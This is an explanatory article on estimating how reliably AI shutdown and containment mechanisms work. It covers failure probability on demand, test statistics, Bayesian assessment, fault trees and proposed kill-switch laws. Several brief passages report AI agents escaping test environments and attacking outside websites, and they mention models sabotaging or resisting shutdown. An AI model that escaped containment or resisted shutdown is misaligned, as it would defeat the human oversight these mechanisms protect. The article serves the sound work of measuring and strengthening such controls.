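# Estimating the probability that an AI containment or shutdown mechanism works

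## What it means for a stop mechanism to work

A stop mechanism is any arrangement for interrupting, pausing or shutting down a running AI system, including the people who must decide to use it. Press reports and legislation usually call it a kill switch. Refineries and chemical plants have long relied on similar automatic shutdown systems. Their engineers estimate how likely a shutdown is to fail, but few AI safeguards come with such an estimate.

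The gap became a political matter in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked outside websites and companies, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Jason Goldman, one of four experts advising California on its response, listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field, in a statement printed in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). The person in charge of a particular AI system faces a more specific question: if this system had to stop now, how likely would the stop be to succeed?

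Four things that people often lump together need to be assessed separately, because a good figure for one is no evidence about the others. Containment limits what an AI system can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or by training it without internet access. It works continuously, without anyone having to make a decision. Monitoring tracks what the system does and raises an alarm, but even a perfect monitor stops nothing by itself. Interruption halts or narrows some of the activity, for example by pausing a job, suspending a customer or slowing output. Full shutdown ends every running copy of the system.

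Even a full shutdown does not delete the model. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This is useful for investigators, but it allows someone to start the system again, so a stop mechanism also has to keep the system off.

### The stop as a chain

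A stop succeeds only if several things happen in order. Someone or something detects the problem. A person with authority decides to stop the system. The command reaches the right people or machines, and they carry it out. Finally, someone confirms that nothing is still running, because a partial stop can look the same as a complete one.

The probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each link, given that the earlier links have worked. If, for illustration, each of the five links works 99% of the time, the chain fails about one time in 20. If the decision comes in time on only 90% of occasions, the chain fails about one time in seven. Making the machinery that carries out the command fail a hundred times less often would then lower the chain's failure probability only from 13.5% to 12.7%.

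Some evidence suggests that real stop mechanisms also combine strong machinery with a weak decision process. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since a company that controls the servers and knows where the system is running can unplug a cable. He is much less confident that anyone would do it, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, adds in the same article that people may have to decide before they have all the information. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the decision depends on whoever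 is on duty, and nobody can test it properly because nobody has settled what the right decision would be.

### Where a stop can act, and who controls it

The command also has to go to someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of levels at which a stop can act, from the hardware up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts in the digital world. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which may not be the company that developed the model. Actions at every level can be narrow or broad. The table gives examples, with the likely owner of each.

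| Level | Narrow and broad actions | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one processor, or a large group | Data-centre operator |
| Data centre | Cut power or connections to part of a site, or all of it | Data-centre operator, often a cloud company |
| Network | Block one internet address, or sever links among many | Network operator or cloud company |
| Software | Halt one agent, or every copy of a model | Developer, or the customer running the agent |
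| Account | Suspend one user, or all users | Company selling access to the model |

The right level depends on the incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the company can suspend that customer's access with little disruption to others. If an agent has left its contained environment without the company noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect the response to need a combination of broader stops and more coordination. Somebody must work out where the incident originates, find the least disruptive action that would end it, reach whoever can take that action, and check the result. Each step takes time, and each hand-over between organisations could fail. Vermeer considers a global stop almost impossible.

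A stop mechanism therefore has a separate reliability for each kind of situation in which people might need it, and a figure measured on misbehaving customer accounts should not be used for escaped agents.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers call an occasion when a safeguard is needed a demand. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard fails to do its job in time when a demand occurs. A useful PFD therefore requires a clear description of the job. For an AI system, that description needs at least a scope (which copies and accounts), a time limit, and a period for which the system must stay stopped. It may also need a limit on side effects if a hospital or a power grid depends on the system.

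A mechanism's PFD depends heavily on the time limit. A mechanism that always stops the AI but needs ten minutes has a PFD of zero if the harm takes an hour to unfold, and a PFD of 1 if the harm takes one minute. The clock should start when the dangerous behaviour starts, because a company that starts timing when somebody presses the button leaves out the time needed to detect the behaviour and decide to act.

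A PFD is the probability that a mechanism fails when it is needed, while a failure rate is the number of failures per unit of time. Rates suit safeguards that work continuously, such as containment, where one can count escapes over hours of operation even if nobody knows how often the system tried to cross the boundary. A stop mechanism is idle nearly all the time, so what matters is whether it works when needed. A failure rate that sounds low can still mean a high PFD if failures go unnoticed. Suppose a part breaks on average once in 10,000 hours and nothing reveals the break. If the rate is constant, the chance that the part has broken by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate per hour. After a year without a test, that chance is 58%, so the part would fail on more than half of the demands arriving at the year's end.

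The number of failed stops to expect also depends on how often demands occur. With a PFD of 1 in 100, a company should expect one failed stop in about 50 years if demands occur twice a year, and about one a year if they occur twice a week.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, provides a common industry scale for these probabilities by assigning safety integrity levels (SILs) to a system's critical functions. According to *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), level 1 is a PFD between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The illustrative chain with five links at 99% falls in level 1, and the version with the slow decision falls short of level 1. To reach level 2, which requires a PFD below 1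 in 100, each of the five links, including the human ones, could fail no more than about once in 500 demands.

### Three ways to fail

The most familiar faults are random ones, such as a burned-out power supply, a server crash or a dropped network connection. Their timing is unpredictable, but they occur at fairly steady rates across large numbers of similar parts. Past counts are therefore good evidence about the future, and engineers can calculate the whole mechanism's PFD from its components' failure rates.

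Design faults, by contrast, cause a failure every time the conditions that trigger them occur. Suppose a stop command was written before the company adopted a second program for scheduling jobs. The command will miss every job that the new scheduler started, so chance affects only whether such jobs are running when the command is needed. A thousand successful tests on the old arrangement would provide no evidence about the fault. Finding it requires a careful review of the design, together with tests whose mix of conditions resembles that of real use (the operational profile). AI developers change their software constantly, and a change can introduce a new design fault into a mechanism with an excellent record.

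An opponent can also make the mechanism fail. The opponent may be an outside attacker, an insider, or the AI system itself. Past performance is a poor guide to these failures because an opponent looks for conditions in which the safeguard is weak, rather than sampling conditions at random. The probability of failure depends on what the opponent knows, wants and can do, and it can jump when a company installs a more capable model behind the same safeguard. Relevant evidence comes from skilled people trying to defeat the mechanism and from experiments on how models respond to being stopped, but it covers only opponents about as capable as those in the test.

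A probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from component failure rates alone covers only random faults. Even if it is correct, it may leave out most of the risk.

### Chance and ignorance

The same probability of failure can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose engineers know that one mechanism's PFD is exactly 1 in 100. A second mechanism either never fails or fails one time in 50, and they think these are equally likely. Both mechanisms have a 1 in 100 probability of failing on the next demand. If both then pass 200 realistic tests, the first still has a PFD of 1 in 100, because the engineers already knew that figure and the run was luck. The estimate for the second drops to about 1 in 2,900, because the run makes it much more likely that the mechanism never fails.

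Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains even when the true probability is known, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true probability. Testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For AI stop mechanisms, epistemic uncertainty is probably much larger than aleatory uncertainty, because the systems are new and the mechanisms have rarely been needed in practice. A figure such as "1 in 100" on its own therefore doesn't show how little evidence may support it.

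Zhao and colleagues met the same problem with an underwater robot for inspecting and repairing offshore wind turbines. They criticise the usual methods for putting single-number estimates of failure rates into a calculation that can amplify their errors, and they compute ranges instead. For events nobody has yet observed, such as a catastrophic failure, they found the estimate highly sensitive to the probabilities assumed beforehand. They therefore ask experts only for rough beliefs, such as how likely the PFD is to lie in each SIL band, and calculate the lowest and highest estimates compatible with those beliefs. The same difficulty applies to a stop mechanism that has never faced a real demand, so an honest estimate of its failure probability would be a range or an upper confidence bound (the highest failure probability that the tests have not ruled out).

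### Fail-safe design and spurious trips

A fail-safe design makes some failures harmless by stopping the system whenever the stop mechanism loses a part or a signal. Nitzberg's example, in Hall, is a keep-alive signal for the chips in a data centre: "Every minute, some message must come in." If no message arrives, the chip does not operate. A broken connection therefore halts the AI system, whereas it would block an ordinary stop command and leave the system running.

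The drawback is the spurious trip, a stop that happens when none was needed. One message a minute is 525,600 messages a year. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, a single chip will stop needlessly about once every two years, and a data centre with 100,000 chips will see more than 140 needless stops a day. Making the chips wait for three missing messages in a row would prevent nearly all of these trips if losses were independent, but it would delay every genuine stop by two minutes. Losses are often not independent, though. A network outage would block consecutive messages to every chip at once and shut down the whole site.

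Frequent spurious trips also give staff a reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown, or to ask for a less sensitive trigger. A low PFD is easy to achieve if nobody minds spurious trips (a system that is always off has a PFD of zero), so the PFD and the spurious trip rate should be reported together. A fail-safe design also doesn't help with detecting the problem or deciding to act, because someone still has to choose to withhold the signal.

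### What the kill-switch proposals would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, are sponsoring the bill in Congress, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that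 depends on it to a backup.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order any of these actions. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so, and the department would verify this by audit, telemetry or inspection. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order.

The bill covers the last links of the chain best: carrying out the command and confirming the result. For detection, it requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which may help investigators but is far too slow to start an emergency stop. It sets no maximum PFD, requires no routine test and gives no time limit in minutes or hours. The audit follows a real order, so it would show whether the mechanism worked on that occasion but would not provide an estimate beforehand. Companies would have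 to report sabotage of a shutdown instruction only if it happened outside structured testing. They would not have to report sabotage seen in tests, which is likely to be the most plentiful evidence about failures caused by an opponent. The Secretary's annual rules, or the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill would require the department to publish, could still add a numerical limit later.

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 directed two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California might require a shutoff, an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years before. The order did not itself require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted. The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*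 (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills along these lines from 7 December.

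The order did not require a measured reliability, and the published summary of the recommendations contains no failure probability. Verification and demonstration come closer to providing a failure probability than the federal bill's "technical capability", because they require evidence before an emergency. The legislature has yet to write the details that will determine how much evidence is required. A mechanism that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single demonstration. To produce a figure, the law would have to require repeated tests under stated conditions, with a time limit and a published count of the failures.

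## What a run of successful tests can prove

Suppose a company runs *n* realistic tests of its stop mechanism, and the mechanism works every time. If its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is *p* and the tests are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the others), the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A mechanism that fails one time in five would usually pass a single test, but it would pass 10 in a row only about 11% of the time and 20 in a row about 1% of the time. A long run of successes is therefore strong evidence against a high PFD.

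### The rule of three

The usual convention is to rule out any PFD that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* once *n* exceeds about 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 300 successful tests the exact bound is 0.99%, and the shortcut gives 1%.

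Solving the same formula for *n* gives the number of tests a company must pass without a failure to support a given PFD.

| PFD to support | Safety integrity level it would reach | Tests at 90% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

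Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, but demonstrating a PFD ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Suppose one of 300 stop drills fails. The bound becomes the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure, (1 − *p*)^300 + 300*p*(1 − *p*)^299, equals 5%. This is about 1.6%, up from 1% for a perfect record, so the company can no longer claim a PFD below 1 in 100. It would need 473 drills with no more than one failure to make that claim. It also has to fix the number of drills in advance, because adding drills until the record looks good gives a bad mechanism extra chances to pass.

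The 95% means that a mechanism with a PFD worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. It does not mean that a mechanism that has passed is 95% likely to be good. Imagine 100 mechanisms, of which five are perfect and 95 fail one time in 100. If each is tested 299 times, about five of the faulty ones will pass every test by luck, along with the five perfect ones. A mechanism that passes every test would then have only about an even chance of being perfect.

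### Adding prior beliefs

To calculate the probability that a mechanism is good, an assessor has to start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible PFD before any results are seen. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results. The most convenient prior for this problem is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1)(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The parameters act like counts of earlier failures and successes. After *n* tests with *r* failures, the updated distribution is also a beta, with parameters *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*, and the expected PFD is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

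Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives the uniform prior, in which every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It is often used to represent ignorance. After 300 successes, the expected PFD is 1 in 302 and the 95% bound is 0.99%, the same as the earlier bound to two decimal places.

Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* tests all succeed after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A company with 300 successful drills can be 97% sure that the next ten will succeed, but the chance that the next 300 will all succeed is barely more than half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same result for systems that run continuously, where a period without failure has an even chance of being followed by another just as long.

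The choice of prior matters a great deal when failures are rare. Salako and Zhao describe three assessors who have different beta priors but all expect a PFD of 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 successful tests, the formula above gives them expected PFDs of about 1 in 15,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 110,000. They started with the same average and saw the same results, so the sevenfold gap between the highest and lowest estimates comes entirely from the shapes of their priors. Few people could justify choosing one of these shapes over another.

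### The limits of testing, and the replies

Some industries require reliability far beyond anything in the table. Civil aircraft, for example, are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the even-chance rule, an assessor with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the median is a million hours.

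Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement, but the improvement slows as testing continues. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.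 Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends of six programs and found that removing the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another reply is that a good development process is evidence that a system will work. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the uniform prior gives a chance of 11 in 12 that the next will also succeed, which is far too low for this purpose. Mathematical proofs that a design is correct can do better, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system.

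A more promising reply is to test redundant parts separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's safety method for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Its example uses three sensors, any two of which can trigger the brakes. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the calculated chance that the complete system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching that estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

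The saving depends entirely on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence when reliability is very high. Suppose that two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours. A century of tests would probably show no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs each and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

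*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to avoid part of this problem by pairing a complicated safeguard with one so simple that it may contain no design faults. The simple one works on every demand if it has no such faults, so design faults can defeat the pair only if the complicated one fails and the simple one contains a fault. Suppose that the complicated safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one contains a fault. If the doubts about the two are unrelated, the chance that design faults defeat the pair on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. A company might pair a software stop command with a plain power cut-off, though it would still need evidence that the chance of a design fault in the cut-off is no more than 1 in 100.

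The practical advice is less pessimistic than the impossibility results may suggest. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

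Butler and Finelli allow an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month but takes a tenth of a second to test, testing could demonstrate even their extreme target in 16 days. They considered such systems unusual, because slow systems tend to take longer over each input and somebody must also check each answer. Stop mechanisms fit the exception fairly closely. If a test of an automated stop command takes ten minutes, including the check that nothing is still running, a company can complete 2,995 tests in three weeks and 29,956 in about seven months. Weekly drills with the real decision-makers would take nearly six years to reach 299 and 57 years to reach 2,995. Testing can therefore support a low PFD for the machinery, but only a modestly low one for the whole chain, which includes people.

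### Using only the beliefs one can defend

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which responds to the problem of the three assessors. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as those beliefs allow. A company that wants to claim a PFD of at most 1 in 1,000 might use it as follows.

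1. The assessor states a limited belief. For example, experience with similar mechanisms might justify being 80% sure that the PFD is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The assessor takes no position on how the 80% spreads out below that value, or on how the other 20% spreads out above it.
2. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The method considers all of them and picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after a run of successes.
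3. That prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value that the belief permits. It puts the whole 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a run of successes is hardest to distinguish from that of a good mechanism.
4. Bayes' theorem then updates this prior. A mechanism with a PFD of 1 in 10,000 has an 84% chance of passing 1,731 tests, and one with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 has an 18% chance. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 95% confidence in the claim.

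The assessor therefore needs 1,731 successful tests, compared with 2,995 under the classical formula. An assessor who was 90% sure at the start would need 830, one who was 50% sure would need 3,270, and one who was 10% sure would need 5,710. CBI can therefore require fewer or more tests than the classical formula, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents than human drivers. CBI requires 69 million if the maker starts out 90% confident that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if it starts out 10% confident.

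The reduction to 1,731 tests is justified only if the prior belief is, so a regulator should ask for the evidence behind the 80% before accepting that number. In this example, no number of successes would support a PFD below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower values.

The worst prior also depends on the question, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that using the prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. Before any tests, the prior in step 3 gives an expected PFD of about 1 in 3,600. But the assessor's stated belief is also consistent with a 20% chance that the mechanism never works, which would make the expected PFD 20%.

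### When the tests resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent tests, an assumption that stop drills can easily violate. If a company runs 300 drills in 30 batches of ten, and the ten drills in a batch share a configuration that makes them all succeed or all fail, the company has effectively run 30 tests. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Companies rarely know how closely their tests resemble one another, and Salako and Zhao studied what follows when an assessor only suspects a resemblance. Besides the PFD, their model includes the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The tests are independent if this probability equals the PFD and positively correlated if it is higher, in which case successes and failures come in clusters. The assessor states how likely positive correlation is, and CBI finds the worst prior consistent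 with that judgment.

They found that if an assessor even slightly suspects that test results are positively correlated, confidence in the claim rises at first but then falls towards zero as the successes continue. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the method to assessors with only limited beliefs about the PFD. The table applies that version to a company that is 75% sure its mechanism's PFD is at most 1 in 1,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 100.

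| Successful tests, no failures | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% suspicion of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 96% |
| 540 | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

This is because a mechanism may have a perfect record either because it is good or because the tests are so alike that each one repeats the first. If the tests all repeat the first, a mechanism with a PFD just above 1 in 100 has a 99% chance of passing all of them, however many there are. If the tests are independent, a mechanism with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000. After 10,000 passes, repetition is a much better explanation of the record than a good mechanism,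 even though the company thought repetition unlikely at the start.

The test record is now better than the company's stated beliefs would predict, and the company needs to find out why. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy, or that the procedure for checking results may miss failures. The fall in confidence does not mean that testing harms the mechanism, or that the company should stop after 540 tests. When the fall begins depends on how pessimistic the worst prior is. If the company could justify some belief in a PFD far below 1 in 1,000, its confidence would fall much later.

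Salako and Zhao illustrate both possibilities with nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. Their first paper uses a target PFD of 1 in 10,000, the figure for the hard-wired backup at Britain's Sizewell B power station. (The software-based primary system had a target of 1 in 1,000.) With a 5% suspicion of positive correlation, all three of their assessors became more confident that the system met the target, and then less confident.

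In the companion paper, the protection system is simple enough that the assessor is 70% sure it has no faults. A fault-free system would pass any number of tests, so this explanation always remains plausible, and confidence levels off instead of collapsing. The ceiling is approximately 0.7/(0.7 + *s*), where *s* is the suspicion of positive correlation. A suspicion of 5% limits confidence to 93%, so no number of successes would give 95% confidence. To make 95% possible, the assessor would have to reduce the suspicion below 3.7% by other means, such as varying the test conditions and checking the results independently.

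### After a failure

A few failures can help build confidence, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that every test repeats the first one. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving car example, confidence could then approach certainty, but only after a very large number of further successes.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a system must handle before a cautious assessor can assign a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed, assuming independent tests. With a uniform prior, the system must handle 4,602 demands if there are no failures, 9,229 if there is one, and 46,239 if there are nine. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of PFD, with boundaries at 1 in a million and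 1 in 10,000, and used the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. The required numbers rose to 46,861, 52,320 and 245,460. For a system with no failures, assuming the exact shape of the uniform prior therefore reduces the number of tests required by more than 40,000.

Testing can be futile if an assessor's prior beliefs are too coarse. If the upper boundary in this example were above about 1 in 4,600, then after a single failure no number of later successes could justify the 99%. The worst prior would place the PFD at or above that boundary, and successes could not move it below. Before testing begins, the assessor therefore needs evidence that the PFD is low and within a fairly narrow range.

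After a failed test, engineers usually fix the fault and start counting again. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that redesigning a robot after a catastrophic failure makes the failure data obsolete. The remaining data contain no failures, so standard methods underestimate the risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule, from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, under which engineers keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. A system that fails on its 1,000th test would need 5,602 tests in total if the count restarts under the uniform prior, and 9,229 under the cautious rule. The cautious rule seems the better default for stop mechanisms, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

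### Matching the tests to real use

Even independent tests give a valid bound only if their mix of conditions matches the operational profile. Suppose that 5% of real emergencies involve agents running on two cloud providers at once, and that none of the company's drills do. After 300 successes, the bound is about 1% for the conditions in the drills, but there is no bound for the other 5% of cases. The overall PFD could be as high as 5.9%, and more drills of the same kind could never bring the bound below 5%. Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that engineers had no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

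The operational profile of an AI stop mechanism is particularly hard to know because real demands have been rare. The company has to guess what share of emergencies will arise at night, during a network outage or in the middle of a large training run. It can then choose drill conditions at random in those proportions, or test each condition separately and weight the results accordingly. Testing separately lets other people substitute their own guesses. Neither approach covers failures caused by an opponent.

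The company must also notice every failure. If its checks detect only half of the incomplete stops, the bound after 300 apparent successes doubles to 2%. If the checks can never detect a certain kind of failure, such as a copy running on an account that nobody monitors, the tests provide no bound on how often that failure happens.

### When the model or the infrastructure changes

A test record applies to the version that the company tested. The strictest response to a change is to restart the count of successful tests from zero, but this is hard to sustain. A company that changes its infrastructure every month would need about ten tests a day to reach 299 before the next change, and about 100 a day to reach 2,995.

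Zhao, Salako and colleagues instead propose carrying over some of the old record, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. It needs 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. That is far more than the old version needed, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version was safe but has only a weaker belief about the new one, that it is no worse than the old.

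For a stop mechanism with a target probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 1,000, and a 90% prior belief that its PFD is at most 1 in 100,000, the same formula requires 755 successful tests of the original version. After a change, the new version needs no additional tests, about 200, or about 1,900, depending on which of the same three degrees of certainty applies.

How sure a company can be that its old tests still apply depends on what has changed. After adopting a new job scheduler, the company should probably discard its old tests of the stop command. A new model doesn't change the power switch, but it may be harder to monitor or better at resisting a stop. If the new model is more capable, the company has little reason to be 99% sure that it is neither. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, might keep a car's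 overall failure rate roughly constant while that software changes. They add that each change can alter the kinds of failure that the safety system has to handle. Similarly, a company that kept its stop machinery separate from the model could reuse its tests of the machinery, but it would have to repeat its tests of detection with each new model.

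## Calculating reliability from the parts with fault trees

A stop chain that includes people is too slow to test as a whole as often as needed. For systems like this, engineers often estimate how likely each part is to fail and calculate the reliability of the whole from those estimates.

A fault tree is a diagram used to calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. It traces an unwanted event back through its causes to failures whose probabilities somebody can estimate. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing improved the technique, and WASH-1400, a study of nuclear reactor accidents, later used it extensively.

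### Gates and minimal cut sets

A fault tree connects an unwanted event, called the top event, to its causes through gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur. If the inputs are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the output of an AND gate has probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …. The output of an OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, which is close to the sum of the input probabilities when they are small.

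If a stop command travels over one network and can run on either of two servers, it fails when the network fails or both servers fail. A cut set is any combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, and a minimal cut set is one that would no longer be enough if any failure were removed. The minimal cut sets here are the network failure alone and the two server failures together. If each part fails independently one time in 100, the command fails 1.01% of the time, and the network accounts for nearly all of that. Listing the minimal cut sets shows where a single failure can defeat the whole mechanism.

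The top event needs a precise definition. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that analysts define it wrongly "a surprising number of times", and advise defining success first. For a stop mechanism, success might mean that every copy of a harmful job has stopped within 30 minutes of the first harmful action. A spurious trip is a different top event and needs its own tree.

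They also advise moving down the tree one immediate cause at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or a lack of water reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to "the water company has turned off the supply" will miss the possibility that the tap is blocked.

### A tree for the stop chain

The following tree applies the method to a stop mechanism with a single command channel. The percentages are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it having worked.

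**Top event: a harmful AI job is still running after the time limit.** An OR gate connects it to four causes:

- Nobody detects the problem in time (5%).
- People detect it but decide too late (10%).
- They decide in time but the stop command fails (1%).
- The command works but a copy is running elsewhere, and nobody finds it in time (2%).

The probability of the top event is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 17%. Any one of the four causes is enough, so each is a minimal cut set.

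Suppose the company builds a second command channel that also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first. An AND gate replaces the third cause, because both channels must fail before the command fails. The probability that the command fails drops from 1% to 0.01%, but the total probability of failure only falls to about 16%. The table compares this with other improvements.

| Change to the invented mechanism | Probability of the top event |
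|---|---|
| No change | 17.0% |
| Second, independent command channel | 16.2% |
| Command never fails | 16.2% |
| No copies running elsewhere | 15.4% |
| Late decisions halved, to 5% | 12.4% |
| Detection never fails | 12.7% |
| Decision always in time | 7.8% |

Halving the number of late decisions helps more than five times as much as adding the second channel. Either channel can stop the system by mistake, so adding the second also doubles the number of spurious trips from the command machinery if both are equally prone to them.

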